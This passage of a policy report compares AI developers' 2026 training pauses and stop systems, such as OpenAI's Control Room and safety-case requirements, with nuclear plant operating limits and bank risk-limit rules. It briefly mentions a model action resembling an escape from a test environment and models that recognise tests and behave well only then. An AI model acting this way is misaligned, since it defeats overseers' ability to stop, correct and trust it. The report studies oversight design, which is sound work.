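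An incident also triggered Anthropic's pause. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was enforcing a capability threshold, and managers chose the scope and length of both pauses. Anthropic asked METR to review what had happened. It also built a system that blocks any action that looks like an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The task therefore stops before a person judges the action, whereas under OpenAI's 30-minute rule the human judgment comes first.

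Some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. The timing fits, but the incidents alone would also explain the pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry in place of "ad-hoc decisions".

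### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay and its 14-day wait. The delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, and runs from November to January.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company would use the time to improve its security and its work on alignment.

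Anthropic had already decided on the delay by 26 October, when it filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus mentioned a recent decision to put off pretraining for more than a month. The stated reason was to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met in a filing two weeks later, on 10 November, so that finding can't have triggered the delay, although managers may have seen it coming.

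The 14-day wait is a standing rule that applies after Anthropic trains any model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It covers research aimed at making future models more capable, but research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, according to Tech Trenches. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

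The delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety. That condition is related to the danger, but the company can relax it if a rival is catching up. The 14-day wait ends on a fixed date, so nobody can shorten it for commercial reasons without breaking the rule, and an employee could detect a violation by checking the dates against a record of who used the model. But the wait does not require anyone to show that the model is safe. If researchers found something worrying on the thirteenth day, they would need another rule, or a manager's decision, to keep the model out of capabilities research on the fifteenth.

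The wait also leaves the company to decide whether a model advances the frontier and which work counts as capabilities research rather than safety research. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could make it both safer and more useful.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can check neither measure. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see pretraining begin. The blog also finds no commitment to have anyone verify the 14 days or to publish a log of which jobs used the new model. The blog is hostile to Anthropic and suspects that the company timed its warnings to suit its stock market listing. It concedes that it can't prove this, but its objection about checking doesn't depend on that suspicion.

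This objection is somewhat weaker against the delay than against the 14-day wait. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and they are probably the best available check on the wait. According to Tech Trenches, he suggests that an evaluator could judge where capabilities research begins. If evaluators could also see which jobs had used a new model, they could confirm the wait fairly easily. Confirming that Anthropic's safety work was good enough to end the delay would be much harder.

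Amodei also made a larger promise, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Stopping is about the strongest response possible, but it would depend on a change in the company's own beliefs.

### The stops compared

The table sets out the answers for the six stops and the standing wait.

| Stop | Limit set beforehand? | Consequence fixed? | Who decided | How long | Who was told | Release condition |
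|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra work, from 7 August | Yes, the Critical cyber level | Partly; the framework promised a halt, but only some work paused | OpenAI management | Varied by workload; much still paused on 18 August | The public, within a day | Each workload must meet the stricter controls |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | No | No | OpenAI management | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | The public, on 18 August | Stronger environments and monitoring; "more evidence of alignment" for the largest run |
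| OpenAI: work with outside tools, after 20 September | No capability limit; a monitor's alert on one run | For that run, but the automatic stop failed; not for the wider halt | Staff ended the run; management ordered the halt | At most eleven days, to 1 October | The public, the same month | Gap closed and no similar problem in new tests |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not for the behaviour at issue | No | OpenAI management | Still held back on 18 November | The press reported it first | OpenAI's own safety standards |
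| Anthropic: cyber evaluations and training environments, summer | No | No | Anthropic management | Several weeks | The public, around the end of August | None reported |
| Anthropic: pretraining of the next model | No | No | Anthropic management | At least six weeks, November to January | Investors on 26 October; the public on 30 November | The company's satisfaction with its safety progress |
| Anthropic: wait before capabilities research | Applies to any model that "advances the frontier" | Yes | No fresh decision to wait; staff judge which models count | 14 days | The public, on 30 November | None beyond the 14 days |

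This record gives some support to discretion. Managers at both companies stopped expensive work several times when no published rule required it. If they had relied only on their capability thresholds, they would have had no reason to pause after the July incidents.

The companies' thresholds covered what their models could do, but the events that stopped work were mostly failures of control. Developers can measure such failures and set limits on them in advance, as Campos and colleagues propose with their key control indicators. OpenAI has since moved in this direction for individual research jobs.

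### Control Room, an automatic stop for single jobs

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off any research job from the models it uses. Its own page on the system bears the title *Control Room: A central system to track and stop model workloads across our research infrastructure*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the main steps, which work roughly like this:

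1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or a round of tests, and the job receives a unique identifier from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
3. A researcher or a monitoring system can send Control Room an order to stop the job.
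4. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engines refuse all its later requests.

The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the engines handle so many requests that they briefly store recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

The refusal applies to every engine and every model that the job might use. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the rest of the job's code may keep running but can no longer get output from a model. OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because research teams write their own job code and change it often, while all research jobs depend on a small number of engine designs. A mistake in one team's code should therefore not disable the stop. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also searches continuously for engines started without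 Control Room, whether by accident or on purpose.

If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject every request until it is working again, a design engineers call failing closed. Work at a company normally continues until a manager intervenes, but here a loss of control over the jobs stops them all. The drawback is that a fault in one service can halt research across the company. At launch, this design applied to all research on frontier models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to its other research within days.

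Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026), a Hungarian report, quotes OpenAI's announcement that output stops within 35 seconds "of a decision to intervene". That figure excludes the time taken to notice a problem and decide to act. In September, an order to Control Room at the moment of the alert would have ended the run about two and a half hours sooner. If the alert had gone to the same uncertain staff, Control Room would have saved almost no time, because they would have taken just as long to give the order.

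The most important factor, then, is which alerts lead directly to a stop. All of OpenAI's reinforcement learning jobs with frontier models have a monitor, which is another model that reviews what the model in training does. Diario TI reports that the monitoring system can order a stop itself if the problem is serious enough. The response to those alerts is fully automatic, while a person still has to decide on less serious ones. OpenAI sets the dividing line, so it can make the system more or less automatic without changing Control Room.

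All the evidence that the system works comes from OpenAI. CIOL points out that the company has published no independent test results, and no figures on how many jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI says it can already withdraw models quickly from its customer services, but Diario TI notes that the company does not say how long this takes.

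### Safety cases before work starts

Control Room can stop a job that is already running. OpenAI also now requires every research job in which a model works as an agent, taking actions on its own, to be linked to an approved safety case before it starts.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September during the halt, was more tentative. OpenAI wrote that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Six weeks later, any agentic research job needed an approved safety case. OpenAI may have made fast progress, but it seems more likely that it was accepting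 something less than the full safety cases it had described in September, though a modest safety case may still be much better than none.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the alignment, containment and monitoring measures in OpenAI's September guidelines. OpenAI proposed that developers clean up training data that might reward a model for cheating, and keep unalterable records of what agents do. It also proposed an alert that calls a member of staff and automatically pauses the affected run, the step that had failed a week earlier.

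Under one of the proposals, developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further work, a kind of limit that the capability thresholds lacked. A model that can recognise a test may behave well only while the test lasts, which would make its other safety results less reliable. A developer could attach an automatic stop to this measurement before anything had gone wrong.

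A safety case also moves the burden of proof. In August, OpenAI had to find a reason to stop its reinforcement learning runs. Under the new requirement, work doesn't begin until someone approves the researchers' case for it. This helps most when a danger is new and no one has thought to set a limit on it, provided that reviewers ask about more than the known risks.

Whoever approves the safety cases now makes the judgment. In its November account of its risk management, OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether the protections at each stage are sufficient, and that a board committee oversees them. That leaves room for research teams to approve much of one another's work. The pressure to approve will probably grow with the number of jobs, since each unapproved case delays an experiment. If OpenAI published how many safety cases its reviewers had rejected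 or sent back, outsiders would have some evidence of whether the requirement ever stops anything.

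## Deadlines that end in shutdown: operating limits at nuclear plants

When a safety pump fails at a US nuclear plant, the plant's licence gives the staff a fixed number of hours to repair it and, if they can't repair it in time, a further number of hours to shut down the reactor. Nobody has to decide whether the fault justifies the shutdown. OpenAI's managers had no such schedule when they paused research in the summer of 2026.

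Engineers call these licence conditions *technical specifications*. A plant's owner derives them from an analysis of the accidents the plant must withstand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, must approve them and any later changes. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text from 2013, gives an example. If the safety analysis uses a maximum cooling-system pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the limit is 1,325.

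### Three layers of limit

The federal rule on technical specifications, section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36), sets three layers of limits for reactors, each with its own consequence (eCFR, *Technical specifications*).

A *safety limit* bounds a quantity such as pressure to protect the physical barriers that keep radioactive material in. If a reactor exceeds one, the owner must shut it down, notify the NRC, find the cause and record the steps taken to prevent a repeat. The reactor can't restart until the NRC authorises it.

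*Limiting safety system settings* are the values at which automatic equipment acts. Engineers must choose them so that the equipment corrects the problem before the reactor reaches the safety limit. With a pressure limit of 1,325, the automatic shutdown, or trip, would happen somewhere below that, without waiting for an operator. Plants usually require several sensors to detect the problem before a trip, so that one faulty sensor doesn't stop the reactor. If the automatic system doesn't work, the rule is looser, and the owner must take "appropriate action, which may include shutting down the reactor". OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in September 2026, when their automatic stop failed.

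A *limiting condition for operation* is the minimum equipment or performance required for a reactor to keep running. It concerns the state of the plant's safeguards, so it resembles the control indicators that Campos and colleagues recommend for AI developers. If a plant doesn't meet a condition, the owner must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action that the technical specifications permit. Most of these actions have deadlines.

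The deadline makes sense because plants duplicate their safety equipment. According to a 1980 NRC letter, the limiting conditions generally require all the duplicates to work, so that the plant can still protect itself after any single failure. If one of two pumps is broken, the plant can still cope with an accident, but not if the second pump also fails. The NRC accepts that risk for a short time.

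The rule also requires limiting conditions for instruments that detect serious damage to the reactor's cooling circuit, the starting values that the accident analysis assumes, and the equipment that the analysis relies on to limit an accident. It also requires them for anything that operating experience or a risk calculation has shown to be important for public safety, so a limit can be added later for a weakness that no one foresaw.

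### A broken pump, hour by hour

Suppose a plant has two independent sets of pumps, known as trains, that would force water into the reactor if a pipe burst. At 8 a.m. on a Monday, during a routine test, a pump in one train fails to start. Under the standard technical specifications for reactors designed by Westinghouse, the next four days go roughly like this:

1. On Monday at 8 a.m., the senior operator on shift declares the train *inoperable*. The clock starts when the staff discover the fault, even if the pump broke a week earlier.
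2. The plant has 72 hours, until Thursday at 8 a.m., to restore the train. The NRC calls this allowance a *completion time*. The reactor can run at full power throughout.
3. If the train still doesn't work on Thursday at 8 a.m., two more clocks start together. The operators must stop the nuclear reaction within 6 hours, by 2 p.m., and must cool the reactor below 350°F within 12 hours, by 8 p.m.
4. If the mechanics repair the pump at 11 a.m. on Thursday, the shutdown requirement ends and the plant can go back to full power.

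The 6 hours and the 12 hours overlap because both start on Thursday morning. The NRC's *Completion Times*, in a certificate for a spent-fuel storage cask, illustrates this convention with two actions due in 12 and 36 hours. A crew that finishes the first in 6 hours has 30 hours left for the second, since the total stays at 36.

The deadlines vary with the fault. Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, an explainer for the Union of Concerned Scientists, uses the example of accumulators, pressurised tanks that push water into the reactor in the first moments of an accident. A Westinghouse plant has 72 hours to correct the amount of boron, which absorbs neutrons, in one tank's water, and 24 hours to correct any other fault in the tank, such as a closed valve. If two tanks are unavailable, the plant gets no repair period and must shut the reactor down within 7 hours. Lochbaum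 points out that an outsider can infer the relative importance of the equipment from these deadlines.

A plant manager can still make decisions during the 72 hours, such as whether to repair or replace the pump, but the consequence of missing the deadline is already set. None of the five AI safety frameworks compared earlier gives a developer a deadline for restoring a failed safeguard. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts is the nearest equivalent, but it specifies no further step if nobody acts.

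### LCO 3.0.3, the catch-all

The technical specifications can't list every combination of faults, so they include a general rule, limiting condition for operation (LCO) 3.0.3. It applies when the plant hasn't carried out the required action for a fault, when the specifications provide no action for it, or when they refer the operators to this rule directly. For example, if both trains of emergency cooling pumps fail, the plant has lost the whole safety function, and the operators go straight to LCO 3.0.3.

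They then have one hour to begin shutting down. At a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in the US, they must stop the nuclear reaction within 7 hours, cool the reactor below 350°F within 13 hours, and cool it below 200°F within 37 hours, all counted from the start of that first hour. They can stop the shutdown once the plant reaches a state in which the limiting condition no longer applies, or earlier if they fix the fault.

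The nuclear industry wants more time before the shutdown begins. Mann (2021), in *Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback*, sent the NRC a proposal numbered TSTF-585 on behalf of the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group. It would keep the one-hour limit but allow 24 hours if the problem was unplanned and the owner "assessed and managed" the risk. For a fault found at 8 a.m. on a Monday, the deadlines would change as follows:

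| Required state | Current rule | Draft, with the 24-hour option |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown begins | 9 a.m. Monday | 8 a.m. Tuesday |
| Nuclear reaction stopped | 3 p.m. Monday | 2 p.m. Tuesday |
| Below 350°F | 9 p.m. Monday | 8 p.m. Tuesday |
| Below 200°F | 9 p.m. Tuesday | 8 p.m. Wednesday |

The main argument against these deadlines is that shutting down can be riskier than the fault. A fast shutdown from full power uses a lot of equipment and procedures at once, and people make more mistakes when they hurry. Most safety equipment sits idle in normal operation, so losing it doesn't disturb the running plant. Mann also complains that the one-hour rule ignores how serious the fault is. The NRC accepts part of this argument. In its enforcement guidance, it treats steady full power and cold shutdown as the two safest states and acknowledges that moving between them may add risk.

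However, the idle equipment is there for when the plant stops being stable, and the proposal would let a reactor run for a day without, for example, any working emergency cooling pumps. Mann's figures can support either side. Technical specifications forced 52 immediate shutdowns between 2010 and 2020, in about 1,000 reactor-years, or roughly one per reactor every 19 years. About half of the shutdowns that began under LCO 3.0.3 ended with the reactor stopping. Mann takes this as evidence that extra time would avoid many shutdowns, but it also means that plants avoided the other half under the existing deadlines.

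An earlier proposal addressed the complaint about seriousness more directly. The NRC's *Technical Specification Improvement for Combustion Engineering Plants to Risk-Inform Requirements* (2006) sought comment on replacing the single hour with periods of 4 to 72 hours, depending on the system. A plant that lost all its high-pressure injection pumps would get 4 hours, and one that lost all its low-pressure pumps would get 24. A plant without its containment sprays would get 12 hours, or 72 if one set of air coolers still worked. The proposal keeps the consequence fixed and writes the judgment about seriousness into the rule, where the NRC and the public can examine it beforehand. The 2021 draft leaves much more of that judgment to the owner at the time.

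The NRC has relaxed these deadlines in the past. Operators of pressurised-water reactors once had one hour to stop the reaction, and now have one hour to prepare and six more to stop it. But the industry proposes such changes for a whole class of reactors, and the NRC reviews them when no particular plant is waiting to hear whether it can stay open.

### Where judgment remains

Even under this system, people decide whether a deadline applies and how long it runs.

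The deadline doesn't start running until somebody declares the equipment inoperable. Sometimes the technical specifications settle this with a number. For example, each accumulator must hold between 7,853 and 8,171 gallons of water, which operators check every 12 hours. In other cases the senior operator has to judge whether a pump that vibrates or leaks a little could still do its job in an accident, using a companion document, the Bases, that explains what the equipment is for. The plant's owner can revise the Bases without prior NRC approval if the revision passes a safety screening, so the owner has some influence over what counts as a breach. A missed test doesn't automatically count as a breach either. The plant can postpone the test without declaring the equipment inoperable if it evaluates and manages the risk.

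Some owners can also extend the repair clock. The NRC approves a programme for the plant once, and the owner's staff then use a computer model of accident risk to calculate how long each repair can safely take. A pump with a standard allowance of 8 days might get 20. The limit is 30 days whatever the model shows, so an error in the model, which the owner builds and runs, can't keep a reactor going for months. If other equipment fails during the repair, the staff must redo the calculation within 12 hours, or sooner if the original deadline is shorter. The owner can't use an extension to take every train of a system out of service deliberately. It can use one after an unexpected loss of every train if, according to the risk model, at least one could still work.

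In an emergency, operators may depart from the technical specifications. The NRC proposed this exception in 1982, noting that its rules at the time allowed no departure under any circumstances. Three years earlier, operators at Three Mile Island had faced a partial meltdown that their procedures did not anticipate. Section 50.54(x) of the federal rules now lets a plant depart from its licence when it must act immediately to protect the public and no adequate action within the rules is apparent. At least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure, according to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. The owner must then report it to the NRC. The exception covers only safety, so a company can't use it to avoid the cost of a shutdown.

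A plant owner that wants to avoid an unnecessary shutdown has to ask the regulator. If a repair needs 80 hours and the limit is 72, the owner can apply for a *notice of enforcement discretion*, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce the licence condition for a short time. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019) gives this authority to the head of a regional office, who needs the agreement of managers at headquarters. The owner must explain why it could not have avoided the problem, how it will reduce the risk during the repair, and why there is no time to amend the licence. It must follow a spoken request with a written one within two working days, even if the NRC refuses, and the NRC must reply in writing within two working days of that.

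The NRC also does its own risk calculation. It subtracts the plant's normal chance of core damage per year from the chance with the equipment out of service, and multiplies the difference by the length of the extension. Suppose the normal chance is 1 in 100,000 a year and the broken pump raises it to 4 in 100,000. A five-day extension then adds

(4 − 1) × 10⁻⁵ × 5/365 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷.

Five days would fall within the NRC's guideline of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but seven days, at about 6 × 10⁻⁷, would exceed it. The owner may support its request with qualitative arguments, since the guideline isn't a strict limit. Requests for more than five days should be rare.

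The agency won't grant a notice for planned maintenance, for operation beyond a safety limit or for "operational expediency". The original deadline still applies while the agency considers the request. If the owner hasn't made its case by the end of the 72 hours, the plant must start shutting down while the discussion continues. This is probably the most useful detail for an AI company that wants to allow overrides, because a pause would begin on time even if the company were still arguing over whether to lift it.

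| Decision | Who makes it | Main restriction | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the equipment inoperable? | Senior licensed operator on shift | Test values and the Bases | The control room log |
| Extend the repair clock | The owner, under a programme that the NRC has approved | 30 days at most | The risk calculation, with every later revision |
| Depart from the licence in an emergency | A licensed senior operator at least | Only to protect the public, when nothing within the rules is adequate | A report to the NRC |
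| Suspend enforcement | NRC regional head, with headquarters' agreement | Temporary and unforeseeable faults; rarely over 5 days | The owner's written request and the NRC's written reply |

A notice of enforcement discretion is an override that the company running a nuclear plant has to request from the regulator, whereas OpenAI's framework gives the final say to OpenAI's own chief executive.

### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

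President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations in May 2025, but as of 9 July 2026, section 50.36, which contains the basic rule on limiting conditions, had not been amended since December 2024.

The NRC published Part 53, a separate set of rules for new reactors of any design, in final form on 30 March 2026. eCFR's *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* requires plants licensed under Part 53 to shut down or follow a permitted remedial action when they don't meet a limiting condition, as older plants must. But the section has no counterpart to the older rule that a reactor beyond a safety limit must stop and wait for the NRC's authorisation. It calls for operating limits but doesn't itself set a fixed consequence for them. According to eCFR, Part 53 also allows a "generally licensed reactor operator", not only a senior operator,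 to approve an emergency departure.

A larger proposal followed on 1 July 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes 17 measures over 553 pages and quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh as wanting to "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". None of the measures it describes changes the limiting conditions or their deadlines, but one could affect them indirectly. It would let owners use risk calculations to show that a change to the plant doesn't need prior approval. The same part of the rules covers screening for changes to the Bases, the document that helps operators decide whether equipment is inoperable, so owners might gain more freedom to change it.

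The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 26 February 2027 as the planned date for the final version. In September the NRC proposed a further overhaul of licensing and oversight that would apply to both existing and new plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The deadlines could therefore still change in 2027.

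### Davis-Besse

A limiting condition applies automatically only after somebody has found the fault. In autumn 2001, the NRC suspected a fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that nobody had yet found, and it had to decide whether to shut down the reactor.

Earlier that year, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had discovered cracks running around some of the nozzles that pass through the lid, or head, of the reactor vessel. If such a crack grew far enough, the pressure could blow a nozzle out and leave a hole in the top of the reactor. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar plants what they had done to look for cracks, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect by 31 December. Davis-Besse was one of them, but its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the next refuelling shutdown, in the spring of 2002.

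Davis-Besse's technical specifications allowed no leakage through the wall of the reactor's cooling system. If anyone had confirmed a leak from a cracked nozzle, the operators would have had six hours to stop the reaction. But a proper inspection of the nozzles required a shutdown, so the operators couldn't get the finding that would have triggered the automatic rule until the plant had already stopped. A company can similarly avoid finding that an AI model has crossed its limit by declining to run a dangerous-capability test.

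In November the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. FirstEnergy argued that the risk was low, and offered to refuel earlier than planned and take precautions in the meantime, such as running the reactor slightly cooler. The agency set the order aside and agreed to a shutdown date of 16 February 2002, almost seven weeks after its original deadline.

The plant shut down on that date. In early March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle discovered a cavity beside it, where boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only the vessel's stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, still held back the pressure, and it wasn't designed to do that alone. The corrosion had taken years, so the compromise didn't cause it, but the reactor had run in that condition for those extra weeks. It stayed shut for about two years.

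The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency independently, concluded in December 2002 that the wish to limit the financial impact on FirstEnergy had largely driven the decision to let the plant run past 31 December 2001. The inspector general also found that the agency had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant down. The legal standard is reasonable assurance of safety, so doubt should have counted against the owner. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman at the time, disputed the finding about the financial motive.

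The staff may well have believed the risk was small. They were judging the danger from cracked nozzles and did not know about the cavity, partly because of the company. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC while trying to keep the plant open. A regulator that decides case by case depends on information from the business that will pay for the shutdown.

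The NRC was independent but still faced commercial pressure, because it could see what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, and the plant would keep running unless the agency issued an order. To justify that order, it needed evidence that only a shutdown could provide. When a pump breaks, by contrast, the owner has to justify continuing to operate. A rule requiring plants to inspect by 31 December or shut down would have put the same burden on FirstEnergy, which would have had to apply for an exception and defend it in writing.

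In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down. The staff had used guidance meant for licence changes, hadn't always followed it, and had mostly failed to document how they applied it. The NRC left a less complete record of its decision to let Davis-Besse run for seven more weeks than an owner would have had to provide when asking for a few extra hours to repair a pump.

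## Reporting breaches upward: risk limits in banks

When a trader at a large US bank exceeds a risk limit, the rules determine who is told, but managers decide what to do about the trade. By contrast, when a safety pump breaks at a US nuclear reactor, the operators have a set number of hours before they must shut the reactor down. US law also requires an automatic response when a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs its losses, falls far enough. Regulators must then impose a series of penalties that ends with closing the bank. American banking has suffered large losses under both discretionary and automatic responses.

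### From the boardroom to the trading desk

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is the part of the US Treasury that supervises national banks. In 2014, after the financial crisis of 2008, it adopted guidelines on how the largest of these banks should govern their risks, as Appendix D to Part 30 of its regulations.

A *risk appetite statement* is at the top and sets out how much risk, and what types, the board and management are willing to take. The board or its risk committee must approve it at least once a year. It must include numerical limits covering the bank's earnings, capital and liquidity (the cash it can raise to pay people who want their money back). Below it are *concentration limits*, which might cap lending to one industry, and limits for individual units such as a trading desk. Together, these lower limits should keep the bank within the limits its board has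 approved.

Adding desks' risk figures together takes some judgment. Suppose one desk could lose $30 million on a bad day and another $40 million. If their losses are unrelated, the combined figure is √(30² + 40²), or $50 million. If the same event hits both desks, it is $70 million. A bank whose board has set a limit of $50 million can give the desks limits of $30 million and $40 million only if it is confident that they won't tend to lose money at the same time.

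The OCC wants limits low enough that managers reduce risk before it threatens the bank's capital. A bank should therefore survive a breach easily, just as a reactor's automatic trip should act well before the pressure reaches the safety limit.

Many banks also set a *warning level* below the limit. A desk with a limit of $50 million might have a warning level of $40 million. At $42 million, the head of the desk gets a message and may have to explain the position. If the limit is *hard*, then at $52 million the desk must cut the position or get permission from someone senior to keep it. If the limit is *soft*, $52 million leads to another conversation. What the bank does when a profitable desk exceeds its limit matters more than whether the limit is called hard or soft. Appendix D does not require warning levels or hard limits.

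### The five steps after a breach

Appendix D requires a bank to have processes for handling breaches, and lists what they must cover. If the desk with the $50 million limit ends Tuesday at $62 million, the bank would do roughly the following:

1. **Identify the breach.** The desk and the bank's independent risk managers, who don't report to anyone running a business unit, compare the day's figure with the limit.
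2. **Grade it by severity.** The bank judges how badly the breach could affect it as a whole. A desk that is $12 million over may barely matter to a bank with $100 billion of capital.
3. **Inform set parties.** The bank must have decided when and how it will tell the board, the desk's managers, the risk managers, the internal auditors and the OCC, depending on severity.
4. **Describe the resolution in writing.** Somebody writes down how the bank has dealt with the breach or will do so.
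5. **Attach consequences.** The bank holds people accountable for reporting and resolving breaches, with consequences that reflect how large, frequent and repeated the breaches are.

None of these steps compels the desk to cut its position. The consequences in the fifth step fall on people, for instance through their bonuses, and may come months later. The written description could record that the desk sold $12 million of risk on Wednesday, that the bank has raised the desk's limit to $65 million, or that a better model now puts the risk at $45 million. The bank also chooses the timetable, because Appendix D sets no deadline for resolving a breach, though it does require routine reports, at least once a quarter, on whether units are keeping to their limits.

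These bank rules still require more than most AI developers have promised. Independent risk managers must tell the board if the chief executive is ignoring the framework or failing to hold business units to it. The chief risk executive has unrestricted access to the board, and only the board or its risk committee can approve their removal. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve AI companies they compared had no comparable officer.

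A written record also makes bad decisions easier to find later and probably makes the people who sign it a little more careful. But an overworked manager can complete all five steps while the position grows.

### Narrower coverage since 2025

Appendix D applies to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In December 2025, the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion (OCC, 2025). That would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The OCC said it wanted to focus on the banks that pose the greatest risk and give the others more freedom to design their own frameworks.

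The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, wants the OCC to go further and consider rescinding the guidelines. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges OCC to rescind heightened supervisory standards threshold* (2026) reports that the association agreed with the regulator that the guidelines were "overly prescriptive". That may be fair to the sections on how a bank should organise its risk staff, but it doesn't fit the breach process well, because the bank sets its own timetable and response. No final rule appears to have followed the proposal, so the $50 billion threshold probably still stands. The OCC can also apply the guidelines to a smaller bank if it considers the bank highly complex or unusually risky.

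Appendix D was never as binding as a nuclear licence. The 1991 law behind it lets the OCC set standards by regulation or by guideline. If a bank fails to meet a standard in a regulation, the OCC must demand a plan for fixing the problem, but if the standard is in a guideline, the OCC can decide whether to demand one. OCC (2014) explains that the agency chose guidelines to keep "supervisory flexibility". If the OCC does ask for a plan, the bank has 30 days to submit one, and the OCC can issue an enforceable order if the plan is inadequate or the bank doesn't carry it out.

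The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), an internal policy issued in August, has since also restricted when the regulator's own examiners can send a bank's board a formal notice to correct a problem. An examiner can now issue one only for a substantive violation of banking law, or for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to, or could cost the deposit insurance fund money. Failing to follow guidelines does not count as a violation.

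Suppose an examiner notices that a desk has been over its limit for three months without anyone acting. If she can't show that material harm is reasonably foreseeable, she can make only an informal "supervisory observation". She can't ask for an action plan or track whether the bank responds. This policy covers every bank the OCC supervises, including the eight that would stay under Appendix D. It sensibly aims to keep examiners from wasting banks' time on paperwork, but persistent breaches tend to look harmless until they cause a loss.

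### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades that had broken its own limits for months. The best public account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The losses predate Appendix D, so they can't show whether its five steps work, but the bank already did much of what those steps later required.

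The Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, made the trades. Its London traders held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The portfolio had begun as insurance against a downturn. In the first three months of 2012, the traders roughly tripled its net size, from $51 billion to $157 billion. Their positions were so large that rivals nicknamed one trader the London Whale.

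The bank tracked the portfolio with five risk measures, and by the end of March the portfolio had breached the limits on all of them. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of limits and advisory levels between January and April. That is about four a trading day, so many were probably the same few limits recorded again each morning. One of the five measures was how much the office would lose if the interest premium on risky companies' debt moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. By mid-April, it was more than 1,000 per cent over its limit.

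*Value-at-risk* (VaR) got the most attention from senior managers. It estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, in JPMorgan's case one in 20. In mid-January, the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days running, and the bank's process sent notices to its most senior executives, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The position did not shrink. The bank did two other things instead:

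- On 23 January, it temporarily raised the limit to $140 million, until the end of the month. Dimon approved the increase by email.
- On 30 January, the Chief Investment Office switched to a new VaR model. The office's measured risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had sold nothing.

The new figure ended the breach and gave the traders room to buy more. Banks can have good reasons to replace a model, and people at JPMorgan believed the old one overstated the risk. But the office had pressed for quick approval while it was in breach, and the new model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand and that contained errors. In May, JPMorgan went back to the old model and announced that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $129 million, almost double the $67 million it had reported a month before.

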